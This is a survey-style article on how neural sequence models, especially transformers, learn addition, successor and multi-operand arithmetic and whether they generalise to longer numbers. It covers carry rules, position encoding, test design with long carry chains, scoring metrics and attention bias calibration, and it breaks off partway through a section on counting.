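# Addition, successor and multi-operand arithmetic as tests of whether neural sequence models learn algorithms that scale with length

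## The tasks, the models and the question they are meant to answer

Digit-by-digit arithmetic is a standard test of what a neural network has learned from examples. Researchers train a network on short sums and then test it on longer ones. The extra digits should make little difference if the network has learned a general procedure for adding, but accuracy falls sharply if it has learned a method that works only for sums of the trained size. The networks in these experiments are sequence models, which read a string of symbols and produce another, usually one symbol at a time.

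Take 478 + 356. In the units column 8 + 6 makes 14, so write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column 7 + 5 plus the carry makes 13, so write 3 and carry 1 again. In the hundreds column 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, with nothing left to carry, and the answer is 834. Every column followed the same rule. It takes two digits, *a* and *b*, and an incoming carry *c*, and it gives a digit to write, *d*, and an outgoing carry, *c′*:

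*d* = (*a* + *b* + *c*) mod 10
*c′* = ⌊(*a* + *b* + *c*) / 10⌋

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by ten, and the brackets mean rounding down. Since 9 + 9 + 1 is 19, the carry never exceeds 1, so the whole rule has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the numbers, so anyone who knows the 200 cases can add numbers of any size by working from right to left until the digits run out.

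Shintani (2026) points out in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* that all 200 cases already occur in sums of two-digit numbers, so a network trained on every two-digit sum has trained on every case of the rule. Shintani trained a very small network on all 10,000 of these sums, and it still got almost no three-digit sums right. Training on every case evidently does not ensure that a network can apply the cases column after column, which is what longer sums test.

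### Three related tasks

In the successor task, the model gets a whole number *n* in digits and must write *n* + 1. This is addition with the second number fixed at 1, and usually only the last digit changes, as when 4271 becomes 4272. If the number ends in 9, other digits change too, so 1299 becomes 1300 and 999 becomes 1000, which is one digit longer than the input. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (Duan, Shi and Xu, 2023) tests this task alongside addition and notes that the successor function is the basic component of the Peano axioms, the standard formal account of the natural numbers. The axioms use it to define addition: *a* + 0 is *a*, and *a* plus the successor of *b* is the successor of *a* + *b*. People add 478 and 356 by working on the digits rather than counting up 356 times, and the networks in these tests have to work on digits too.

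The worked example adds two numbers, or operands. Multi-operand addition has three or more operands in one problem. A model that wrote down running totals could treat it as repeated two-number addition, but a model that must give the total at once has to apply a bigger rule to each column. With *k* operands, each column holds *k* digits and the carry can be as high as *k* − 1, so ten operands can produce a carry of 9. Adding operands enlarges the column rule but adding digits to each operand does not, so results for one kind of lengthening need not hold for the other.

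Multiplication uses digits and carries in the same way as addition, but its column totals are larger. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found carries as high as 30 in products of two four-digit numbers.

### How a transformer reads and writes a sum

Most recent experiments use the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer receives its input as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a vector, so it never receives 478 as a quantity. In arithmetic experiments a token is usually a single digit or sign, so "478+356=" becomes eight tokens. Models built for ordinary text often split numbers less regularly. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (Nogueira, Jiang and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a tokenizer that might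 split 132 into "1" and "32" but 232 into "23" and "2". The model then has to learn how many digits each token stands for. With that default splitting and 1,000 training sums, the paper's model scored zero on numbers of five digits or more. Single-digit tokens also allow a small vocabulary (15 symbols in the work of Duan and colleagues) to represent numbers of any length.

The model writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary as the next symbol, the program running it typically picks the one with the highest score, and the model runs again on the string with that token added. In normal reading order, the 8 of 834 comes first. This order is awkward because, as Nogueira and colleagues explain, the model must work out all the carries before it can write the leading digit correctly. For example, 444 + 355 = 799 but 445 + 355 = 800, so adding one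 to the last digit of one operand changes every digit of the answer. Many experimenters avoid this problem by having the model write the answer backwards, units first.

A transformer also depends on position encoding, which represents where each token is in the sequence. It combines information from different tokens through an operation called attention, which weighs tokens by their content and cannot distinguish 478 from 874 without some further signal. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, describe the classic scheme, in which the tokens are numbered consecutively and the model learns one vector for each number, which is combined with the vector of the token at that position.

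This scheme causes two problems when sums get longer. If no training string had a fortieth token, the model has no trained vector for position 40. Matching digits also move farther apart. The two units digits are four places apart in "478+356" but 21 places apart when the operands have 20 digits, so a model that has learned to look four places back has learned a rule that works only for three-digit sums.

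### What length generalisation means, and why arithmetic is used to test it

Length generalisation is the ability to stay accurate on problems longer than any seen in training. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) uses a typical test, with binary sums of fewer than 20 digits for training and sums of 20 to 60 digits for the longer test. Duan and colleagues set a much stricter standard, which they call complete length generalisation and define as at least 99% accuracy on problems at least ten times the training length. They contrast it with interpolation, which is success on new problems of familiar length. Their ordinary transformers achieved only interpolation. They learned to add numbers of up to about six digits, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on anything longer.

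The practical uses of length generalization go well beyond arithmetic. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes theorem proving among its motivating examples. Long theorem-proving problems are harder than short ones and much rarer in the available data, so a model that could learn to solve them from short ones would be very useful. But proofs are a poor test of whether a model has done this, because nobody can write down the exact procedure it should have learned.

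The rule for addition gives one right answer for every possible input, so experimenters can reasonably ask for perfection, whereas in image recognition they would settle for a low average error. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) makes this argument for simple algorithms in general. A few lines of ordinary code can check every answer, and the wrong answers are often informative. For example, Satariyan and colleagues found that the wrong digits in their trained multiplication networks' answers were almost always off by one, which is what a carry wrong by one would produce.

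A program can also generate as much data as an experiment needs. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) counts 10 billion distinct five-digit addition questions, so a training set can be very large and still leave nearly all of them unseen. The experimenter can choose the problems' properties too. The test sets in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) control the operation, the number of operands, their size and the size of the result. Most importantly, the experimenter can change the length of a problem without changing the rule. Unlike a longer legal question, which is a different question, a longer sum uses the same 200 cases more often.

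Duan and colleagues add the more philosophical reason that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many rules. For example, a rule that adds numbers of up to six digits correctly but writes only zeros for longer ones fits six-digit training data as well as addition does. A model's answers to seven-digit sums therefore depend on biases from sources other than the examples, such as its design or training method, and longer sums reveal those biases.

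### From two-bit sums to transformers

Addition was a difficult case from the start. In the 1985 report *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams described backpropagation, which is still used to train most neural networks, and tested it on adding pairs of two-bit binary numbers. A network can do this with two internal units, one for each carry. But this was the only problem they had found where training reliably got stuck in a poor solution. About half the time, the network got every sum right except 3 + 3, where it left out the carry into the middle bit and output 4. Adding one more internal unit fixed this.

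That network had a fixed number of inputs, so it could not handle longer sums. Recurrent networks removed this limit by processing a sequence step by step and keeping an internal state between steps. In *Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures*, Cottrell and Tsung (1989) trained some on sums of up to three digits in base 4. Their reason still holds. Training can cover only finitely many of the infinitely many possible sums, so the network must learn the underlying rule. A trained network missed 10% of 100 longer sums, and fewer than 1% after a little further training on some of the longer ones. Unlike most later models, though, it had the advantage of receiving the digits one column at a time, already lined up, so it only had to remember the carry and decide when to move on.

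In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained an LSTM (a recurrent network with memory cells that hold information over many steps) to read short Python programs one character at a time and predict what they would print. They also trained it on plain addition, a more familiar benchmark, where it reached 99% accuracy on pairs of nine-digit numbers. This figure somewhat overstates the network's ability, because the experimenters supplied the correct earlier digits when it predicted each digit of the answer, so one mistake could not spoil the next prediction. The result also does not measure length generalisation, because the test numbers were no longer than those used in training.

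A year later, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) focused on length in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. The Neural GPU writes the whole problem into a grid of numbers and applies the same small local update across the grid once for every symbol in the input. A longer sum therefore gets more rounds of computation, whereas a standard transformer applies a fixed number of layers before each output token. They trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and compared the Neural GPU with two recurrent networks, one with an added memory stack (the stack-RNN) and the other an LSTM with attention. The table gives the share of binary additions in which every bit of the answer was right.

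| Bits per operand | Neural GPU | Stack-RNN | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (longest in training) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| 200 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

All three models have the same results at 20 bits, which is a good reason to test them on longer inputs. The Neural GPU's column needs a caveat because Kaiser and Sutskever trained the model 729 times with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of the resulting models worked at 2,000 bits.

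Price and colleagues extended the Neural GPU to decimal arithmetic and found that even models with more than 99% accuracy on long random sums failed when a single carry had to travel through many columns, which random sums rarely require. They trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their random starting point (the seed). In 94% of them, the error rate rose above 50% once a carry had to travel between 7 and 9 digits; the best model did not reach that error rate until 112 digits. They took this as a sign that the models had learned the algorithm less well than their accuracy suggested. Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, fixed the unreliability between runs. All their trained models handled binary multiplication at 100 times the training length with under 1% error, but a low average error can hide carry failures like those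 Price and colleagues found.

Transformers then became the dominant architecture, but initially did worse on this test. Nogueira and colleagues worked with T5, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text. When they followed each digit with a marker for its power of ten, T5 learned to add numbers of up to 60 digits accurately. But models trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit sums, whatever their size. Training on longer numbers helped. When trained on up to 50 digits and tested on 60, the largest model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), reached 98.8%, while one with 770 million reached 44.2%. In one odd failure, a model trained on 30-digit numbers began a 60-digit answer with its place markers in order, jumped from the 38th power of ten to the 27th, and then continued in order to the end.

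Anil and colleagues asked whether making a model larger would be enough for it to solve longer problems. They trained versions of LaMDA, a Google language model, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, and found that all sizes failed on longer problems in much the same way. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, and the other was tracking true-or-false variables through a short program. Neither task is addition, but parity is similar because the simplest method carries one bit of information along the string, much as addition carries a 1. Results improved when a large pretrained model was given a few worked examples in its prompt and wrote out the intermediate steps before the answer.

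*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) calls arithmetic the canonical testbed for algorithmic learning. It estimates that transformers can handle such tasks at two to seven times the training length, even with the best-known aids to formatting and position. The paper's own network is a small recurrent controller that moves over a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. After training on sums of at most three digits, it added 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. It learned from recordings of every step of the schoolbook method, whereas most earlier networks had seen only questions and answers.

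## How a test is made longer and how it is scored

A sum gets longer when its operands have more digits, when it has more operands, or when the model must write more symbols before it finishes. Papers call all three "length", but a model can handle one and fail at another.

### Digits, operands and output

Going from 478 + 356 to 4781 + 3562 adds one digit to each operand. The model then has to apply the same column rule once more, match digits that are farther apart in the string, and handle carries that may pass through more columns. Duan and colleagues measure length by the number of digits in an operand rather than the number of tokens in the whole input.

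Going from 57 + 48 to 57 + 48 + 96 adds an operand but keeps each operand at two digits. The model now has to combine 7, 8 and 6 to write the units digit of the total directly, and with thirty operands it would have to combine thirty digits. The total also gets longer, though slowly. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* that ten two-digit numbers add up to at most 990, but eleven can reach 1089.

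Output gets longer when the model writes out intermediate steps, known as a scratchpad. In the format that Cho and colleagues use, the model answers 57 + 48 + 96 with the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each padded to three digits and written backwards as 000, 750, 501 and 102. With arrows between the totals, the response takes 15 tokens, compared with 3 for the answer alone. Each new total depends only on the previous total and one more operand, so no single step gets harder as operands are added. But the model has to keep track of its position and avoid mistakes over a much longer output. For 30 operands of 30 digits each, the response is 1,023 tokens long, made up of 31 totals of 32 digits each, 30 arrows and an end marker.

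Leading zeros lengthen the string without changing the sum. For example, 49+07=056 and 049+007=0056 are the same sum in two layouts. Shintani's small network got 92% of two-digit sums right in the first layout and 0.08% in the second. Price and colleagues' Neural GPUs had a similar problem with multiplication. They could multiply random 100-digit numbers and 2 × 2, but failed on 2 × 2 with 99 zeros in front of each 2. One trained model got 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded like this. So a model can fail on a longer sum for reasons that have little to do with arithmetic. Padding short sums to the length of the long ones is an easy way to check for this.

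It helps to vary the number of operands and the number of digits separately. Cho and colleagues trained on 2 to 10 operands of up to 10 digits, then tested every combination of 2 to 30 operands and 1 to 30 digits, with 1,000 problems for each of the 870 combinations. Their results therefore show the effect of increasing either number while the other stays fixed. Output length still rises with both, because the running totals become longer and more numerous.

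The mix of lengths in training also matters, and "trained on up to *N* digits" does not specify it. Of the numbers from 0 to 999,999, 90% have six digits and fewer than one in a thousand have three, so picking uniformly from that range yields mostly six-digit numbers. Duan and colleagues picked from a range much like this one. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, instead picked a length uniformly from 1 to 40 and then picked the digits, so their training data had as many one-digit sums as 40-digit sums.

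### Why random sums rarely contain long carries

Most experimenters choose their test numbers at random, which leaves out nearly all the hard cases. In the successor task, a carry travels through *k* or more columns only if the number ends in at least *k* nines, which has probability 10^−*k* for a random number. Duan and colleagues test up to 10,000 random numbers at each length. Even with 10,000, about nine test sets in ten would include no number ending in five or more nines. A model that could handle four trailing nines but not five would therefore usually get a perfect score.

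For addition, consider the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column:

- 45 pairs add up to ten or more, and create a carry whatever arrives from the right.
- 45 pairs add up to eight or less, and absorb any carry that arrives.
- 10 pairs add up to exactly nine, and pass on a carry only if they receive one.

A carry therefore starts in a given column with probability 0.45, and then travels through at least *k* further columns with probability 10^−*k*. Such a carry can start in 100 − *k* columns of a 100-digit sum, so the expected number of them is 0.45 × (100 − *k*) × 10^−*k*, or about 45 × 10^−*k* when *k* is small. The table gives the expected number of long carries in two typical test sets.

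| Columns the carry travels through (at least) | In 10,000 successor problems | In 1,000 sums of 100-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,455 |
| 2 | 100 | 441 |
| 3 | 10 | 44 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The last column matches the tests of Zhou and colleagues, who used 1,000 random sums at each length. They found that errors were about as common with a carry as without one, and concluded that carries were not a major obstacle to length generalisation. Their test can support this only for short carries, since it probably contained about four carries that passed through four or more further digit positions.

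The number base also affects how often long carries occur. In binary, half of all columns pass a carry on, so Price and colleagues put the chance of a carry through *k* columns at 2^−*k*. A carry through ten binary columns is about as likely as one through three decimal columns. Random binary sums are therefore a harder test of carrying than random decimal sums with the same number of digits.

Because long carries are rare, a model can do very well without the full procedure. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, consider a rule that computes the carry into each column from only the *w* columns to its right. The rule has to guess only when each of those columns sums to nine, which has probability 10^−*w*. With *w* = 5, it would get more than 99.9% of random 100-digit sums right, and would stay above 99% up to about 1,000 digits. Testing on longer random sums would therefore do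 little to expose the rule, though a single ten-digit sum chosen to have a long carry could.

### Choosing the carries

A test of carrying therefore has to include long chains of carries on purpose. Kim and No kept every operand at 32 digits and every answer at 33, and varied only the longest run of columns adding up to nine. They trained masked diffusion models, which can fill in the digits of an answer in any order. A network with standard training got all of 10,000 ordinary sums right, and one trained with extra weight on digits that were already easy for it got 99.9% right. But on sums with runs of 28 or more columns, the first network scored 99.2% and the second 2.6%.

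Fixing the length of the operands limits how long a carry chain can get. Price and colleagues added long carries to their training data, but their training sums had 20 digits, so no carry could go farther than 20 columns. The trained models usually handled a carry of that length and failed at 30 columns. To test a longer chain than any in training, an experimenter may have to use longer numbers too, and then either the longer chain or the longer numbers could cause a failure.

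A good test also includes sums in which several columns in a row add up to nine each but receive no carry. In both 5455 + 4545 = 10000 and 5454 + 4545 = 9999, the three left-hand columns each add up to nine, but a carry reaches them only in the first sum. A model that always carried into such columns would pass a test made up only of sums like the first. Kim and No's networks missed some carries and added others where there were none.

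Sums with long carry chains can be the easiest. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested three versions of the language model Olmo-3 on sums of two, four and six digits with different carry patterns. Accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry ran through every column. It was lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggested a long chain but did not form one. Familiarity may partly explain this. Dalton searched the models' public post-training data for 98 of the four-digit test sums and found only 9999 + 1 = 10000. One match cannot account for the whole gap, but it is a good reason to avoid building a carry test from sums that add one to a string of nines.

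With more operands, the carry into a column can affect the carry out of it more often. This happens in one column in ten for two operands, two in ten for three and three in ten for four. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) made a "hard carry" test from three-digit numbers in which every column produces the largest possible carry, which is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. They trained separate models on random sums with two, three and four operands, and these scored 99.99%, 99.48% and 95.17%.

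The test sums become much rarer as operands are added, so the number of operands may not be the only cause of this decline. Counting the digit combinations shows that about one random sum in 7 qualifies with two operands, one in 170 with three and one in 9,300 with four. The four-operand model had therefore seen very few sums of this kind in training.

### What held-out sums of the same length show

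Researchers usually test a machine learning model on a random part of the data that they held back from training. For addition this is a weak test, because the 10,000 two-digit sums contain all 200 cases of the column rule. The units column covers the 100 cases without an incoming carry. The tens column covers the other 100, since each pair of tens digits appears with all 100 possible pairs of units digits, and 45 of those produce a carry.

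Each case also occurs in many sums, and even a case with an incoming carry occurs in 45. If an experimenter holds back a random fifth of the sums, the chance that all 45 end up in that fifth is about 0.2^45, or less than one in 10^31. The other four-fifths are practically certain to contain all 200 cases. Shintani confirmed this by building a lookup table of the column cases in such a training set. The table answered every held-out sum correctly, but the same table got none right when the held-out sums used pairs of units digits that never appeared in training.

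A model that memorised its training sums and ignored operand order could answer most of the held-out sums in a random split. The 10,000 sums count 49 + 7 and 7 + 49 separately, so for about 80% of the held-out sums, the training set contains the same sum with its operands swapped. A perfect score rules out pure memorisation, but it is not evidence that the model can handle a third column or a carry that travels through two further columns, because two-digit sums have neither.

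### Exact match and softer scores

The strictest common score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every digit is right. Papers differ in what they count as the answer. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* also requires the end marker to be right. Cho and colleagues require the whole response to be right, so one wrong digit in a running total makes the problem wrong. In one experiment in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), language models write out every step, but only the final sum is scored.

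Per-digit accuracy is the share of digits that are right, and it can be much higher than exact match. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* digits right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per digit, exact match is 90% for 10 digits, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. So exact match can fall sharply on longer sums even if the model is no worse at any single column. To reach 99% exact match at 100 digits, a model would need to get 99.99% of digits right. To get 90% of 1,023-token responses right, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 tokens.

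In practice, mistakes are often not independent or evenly spread across digits. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of large language models, found that many errors came from getting the carry wrong at a "close carry", a column that adds up to 9 or 10. The study gives the chance of avoiding all such errors as (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of a mistake at each close carry and *n* is the number of close carries rather than digits. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each, the model would get 83% of such sums right, compared with 37% if it had the same chance of a mistake at every digit.

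Mistakes can also cluster in certain answers. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), one model got 53.9% of the parts of its answers right and 28.1% of the answers entirely right. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got 16% of three-part answers entirely right, and fewer of any longer ones. The 53.9% evidently averages answers that are completely right with others that are mostly wrong.

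The error rate can also change as sums get longer. *A model of errors in transformers* fits a single formula for accuracy against length to several language models. For addition, the formula fitted two of them but failed completely for Gemini Pro, possibly because that model used different methods at different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one digit-by-digit method, the formula fitted all three.

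Another problem with per-digit accuracy is that random guesses get about 10% of decimal digits and 50% of binary digits right, so guessing can look like partial success at adding. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), six designs trained on sums of up to 8 digits scored between 15% and 17% at 32 digits, which is close to guessing.

That paper also supplies the correct earlier digits, as Zaremba and Sutskever did with their LSTM. This method, called teacher forcing, makes carrying much easier. In the earlier example, 5455 + 4545, the answer written units first is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. If the model forgets the carry into the tens column, it writes 9 there instead of 0. Without teacher forcing, it may well write 9 in the next two columns and miss the final 1, so only one digit in five is right. With teacher forcing, the test program replaces the wrong 9 with the correct 0 before the model goes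 on. Because the tens digits add up to nine, the model can infer from that 0 that there was a carry into the tens column and that there is another into the hundreds.

Kim and No give the general rule that a carry leaves a column exactly when the sum of its two operand digits is greater than its answer digit. The model can therefore work out the next carry from these digits without having tracked it, and may get the other four digits right. It would then score 80% under teacher forcing, even though it cannot carry through the chain without help.

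### Why the published thresholds do not give a ranking

Researchers often sum up length generalisation as a ratio, such as 2.5 times the training length. The table compares three well-known standards. The first describes a result, the second is a definition set in advance, and the third is the level its authors highlight.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Duan and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
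| Standard | 2.5 times the training length | At least 10 times the training length | 3 times the training length in both digits and operands |
| Exact match | Above 98% | At least 99% | At least 90% |
| Training runs | Best of 10 | Not specified in the definition | Median over several seeds |
| Longest training problems | 40 digits | Mostly 6 digits | 10 operands of 10 digits |
| Longest test problems | 100 digits | 60 digits | 30 operands of 30 digits |

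The ratio of test length to training length is misleading by itself. Going from 6 digits to 60 is a tenfold increase and adds 54 columns, while going from 40 to 100 is a 2.5-fold increase but adds 60. The ratio also depends on the longest training length. Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of model on up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits, and it generalised to 10, 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively. Its ratio rose from 1.0 to 2.5 with no change in design.

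The choice of which training runs to report can matter even more. Zhou and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. If one run in five succeeds, the best of ten runs will succeed 89% of the time and the median less than 1% of the time. The best run is good evidence that a design can learn to add longer numbers, but the median is better evidence of whether it usually will.

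Exact-match scores are not equivalent when answers differ in length. For Cho and colleagues, 90% can mean that 90% of responses had 1,023 correct tokens in a row, which requires a lower error rate per token than getting 99% of 60-digit answers right. Sample size also limits precision, since even a perfect score on 1,000 random sums is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%.

*AI-rithmetic* found that accuracy does not always fall steadily as numbers get longer, so a result at one length may not hold at shorter ones. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a stricter measure for its own sequence tasks. It trains models on sizes up to 32, tests them at every multiple of 16 from 48 to 256, and reports the largest size a model reaches before its first failure, so a success at 256 does not count if the model failed at 64.

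None of the three standards in the table requires long carry chains. The rule that works out each carry from only five columns would meet both standards for adding two numbers, at 100 digits and at 60.

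## Models trained on the successor task

The successor task fixes the second number in an addition at 1, which keeps the carrying but removes almost everything else. This cuts the column rule from 200 cases to 20, because each column now holds one digit and an incoming carry of 0 or 1. The added 1 acts as a carry into the units column. Each digit goes up by 1 if it receives a carry and otherwise stays the same. Only a 9 passes the carry on, becoming 0 as it does, so a digit changes only if every digit to its right is a 9.

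In 4998 + 1, the 8 becomes 9 with no carry, so the answer is 4999. In 4999 + 1, each 9 becomes 0 and carries a 1 to the left until the 4 becomes 5, so the answer is 5000. Changing one digit of the input therefore changes all four digits of the answer.

Adding 1 to most numbers changes only the last digit, as when 4998 becomes 4999. On average, only about 1.1 digits of a random number change, however long the number is. A model that raised the last digit and copied the rest, without ever carrying, would get 90% of random numbers right. A model that scores far below 90% must therefore be failing at something other than carrying.

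### Why ordinary transformers stopped at six digits

Duan and colleagues used an encoder-decoder transformer, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder writes the answer, attending to both the input and the digits it has already written. The model had one encoder layer and six decoder layers, each with eight attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). They padded the inputs with leading zeros and had the model write the units digit first. The training numbers ranged from 0 to 1,048,576, so most had six digits.

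Each model used one of three standard ways of representing position. Sinusoidal encoding adds sine and cosine values that depend on position to each token's vector, RoPE rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position, and ALiBi penalises attention to distant tokens. The sinusoidal and RoPE models scored 100% on six-digit successors and 0% on ten-digit ones. The ALiBi model scored only 1.3% even at six digits.

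Failure to carry cannot explain a score of 0%, since a model that never carried would get 90%. An example from Duan and colleagues suggests that copying is the problem instead. Their sinusoidal model had to add 1 to a 20-digit number ending in 919819. It got the last six digits of the answer right, including the one carry, but made errors in the rest, which it only had to copy. This is consistent with a map of its attention, in which the head they examined attended to the input digit matching each answer digit, but only as far as the sixth digit from the right.

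They then manually restricted the model's attention to a small window that moved one place with each digit of the answer. A transformer computes a score for each token it could attend to and converts the scores into weights, so adding −∞ to the scores of tokens outside the window made their weights zero. At each step, the decoder could attend only to the digits it had just written, the matching input digit and that digit's immediate neighbours, which together provide all the information that the successor rule needs.

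They also introduced cyclic position indexing, which replaces position number *i* with the remainder of *i* divided by a small number *T*. With *T* = 3, the labels run 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. The sixtieth digit then has a label the model has seen many times, and neighbouring digits still have different labels. On the successor task, the window was enough without cyclic indexing. The model scored 100% up to 60 digits whether it used ordinary positions, cyclic positions or no position encoding.

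### Attention bias calibration

To draw the window by hand, the experimenter has to know where the model should attend. Attention bias calibration takes the pattern from a model that already works on short numbers and extends it to long ones:

1. Train an ordinary transformer until it is almost perfect at the training lengths. Run it on a sample of its training problems and record the attention scores of each head in the last decoder layer.
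2. Average each head's scores over the sample. This gives a grid with one row for each output position and one column for each input position. (The digits a model has already written get a grid of their own.)
3. Average the scores along every diagonal and vertical line of the grid.
4. Extend the lines across a larger grid, big enough for the longer problems. Subtract the highest line average from all of them, so that the strongest line gets a bias of 0. Give −∞ to weak lines and to every cell that is not on an extended line.
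5. Combine the directions by keeping the largest value in each cell. A head without any strong lines gets no bias.
6. Train a new model on the same short problems, adding these grids to its attention scores in every layer.

The second training run took 1% to 10% as long as the first. The table gives the percentage of answers that were entirely right.

| Task | Method | 6 digits | 10 digits | 20 digits | 60 digits |
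|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Sinusoidal encoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Successor | Sinusoidal encoding and window | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Successor | Attention bias calibration | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition | Sinusoidal encoding | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | Sinusoidal encoding and window | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | Window and cyclic positions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
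| Addition | Attention bias calibration | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.8 |

For the addition rows with a window, Duan and colleagues interleaved the two operands to put digits of the same place value next to each other, so 49 + 57 became +4597. The calibrated model received sums in their usual layout, without this help, and some of its heads attended to the first operand while others attended to the second.

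The network learned the digit rule and the attention pattern for short inputs from examples, but the calibration procedure extended that pattern to longer inputs. It did so on the assumption that useful attention patterns are straight lines, which suits digit-by-digit tasks. The procedure also needs a first model that succeeds at the training lengths, which ruled out parity, where the ordinary transformer failed even on short inputs. Duan and colleagues do not expect the method in its current form to work on the more complex tasks that language models are used for.

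### What the 60-digit scores leave open

Random test numbers rarely end in long runs of nines. Duan and colleagues' training range contained one number ending in six nines and none ending in seven, and the chance that their 60-digit test set included one ending in seven was about one in a thousand. The 100% score is therefore strong evidence that the model can copy 60 digits and handle short carries, but almost no evidence that it can handle carries longer than those in training. Most of the Neural GPUs that Price and colleagues trained handled short carries but failed on long ones.

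There is some reason to expect better results here, because inside the window the seventh nine in a row looks just like the third. A model that handles short chains therefore has no obvious reason to fail on long ones. A 60-digit number can end in anything from 0 to 60 nines, so only 61 test numbers are needed to cover every possible chain length. A few more, such as 9998, would catch carries that the model adds where there are none.

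The small shortfall in addition is also ambiguous, because two different kinds of error would fit the published figures. If the calibrated model failed whenever a carry had to travel through four or more further columns, it would score about 99.9% on random 20-digit sums and 99.75% on 60-digit ones. If it instead got one digit in 30,000 wrong at random, it would score about 99.9% and 99.8%.

### Successors of numbers the network has not seen

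*Understanding the Countably Infinite*, by Gupta and Varma (2023), uses neural networks to study how children learn the successor function. The experiments test how much the results depend on the way the network represents numbers. They cannot show whether a learned algorithm scales to longer numbers, because the networks have a fixed number of inputs and handle only the numbers 0 to 98.

The count-list network has a separate input and output unit for every number, so 28 and 29 share no units. The place-value network has ten units for the tens digit and ten for the ones digit. Gupta and Varma trained each kind 25 times on a random 80% of the 99 number pairs and tested it on the rest.

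The count-list network learned every training pair but got every held-out pair wrong in all 25 runs. This was practically inevitable because nothing in the training data connects a held-out number to its successor. If 47 is held out, its input unit is never active during training, and 48 is never the correct answer.

The place-value network got 93% of its training pairs right and 24% of the held-out ones. The training pairs contained enough information for a much higher held-out score. If 47 is held out, for example, other pairs still show a final 7 becoming 8 and a tens digit of 4 staying the same. Only the nine numbers from 9 to 89 that end in 9 require a change that appears in no other pair (39 is the only number whose tens digit changes from 3 to 4), and a network that missed all of these could still score about 91%. Splitting numbers into digits makes generalisation possible, but these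 very small networks, with three hidden layers of eight units each, mostly did not generalise.

The place-value network's internal representations did reflect the tens boundaries. Gupta and Varma measured the similarity between its representations of consecutive numbers, on a scale where 1 means the two point in the same direction. The average was 0.74 within a decade and 0.65 across a boundary such as 29 to 30. The count-list network showed no such difference.

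They use the two networks to model a younger child, who has memorised a list of number words, perhaps up to 50 or 100, and an older child, who knows the rules that generate the words. They cite an experiment by Cheung, Rubenson and Barner with children aged four to seven. Only those of about five and a half to six could both name successors and explain whether every number has one. The transition seems to be gradual. According to *Starting small*, some children can work out that one more than five is six, but not that one more than twenty-five is twenty-six, even though they can recite both numbers when counting.

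Psychologists also have to distinguish memorization from knowledge of a rule. *Everything is Infinite* tests for this by asking children for the next number in an invented language, with prompts such as "Mobi-five" and "Mobi-nine". Gupta and Varma qualify their comparison with children, noting that their networks needed correct answers to learn from and far more repetition than a child gets. The two networks also learn formally different tasks, so their scores are hard to compare directly.

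### Counting items beyond the trained range

Counting also tests the successor function. Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, gave models a row of identical symbols and had them write the running count under each one. Every number, including multi-digit ones like 51, was a single token, so the task involved no carries. Models trained on counts up to 50 were tested on counts up to 100.

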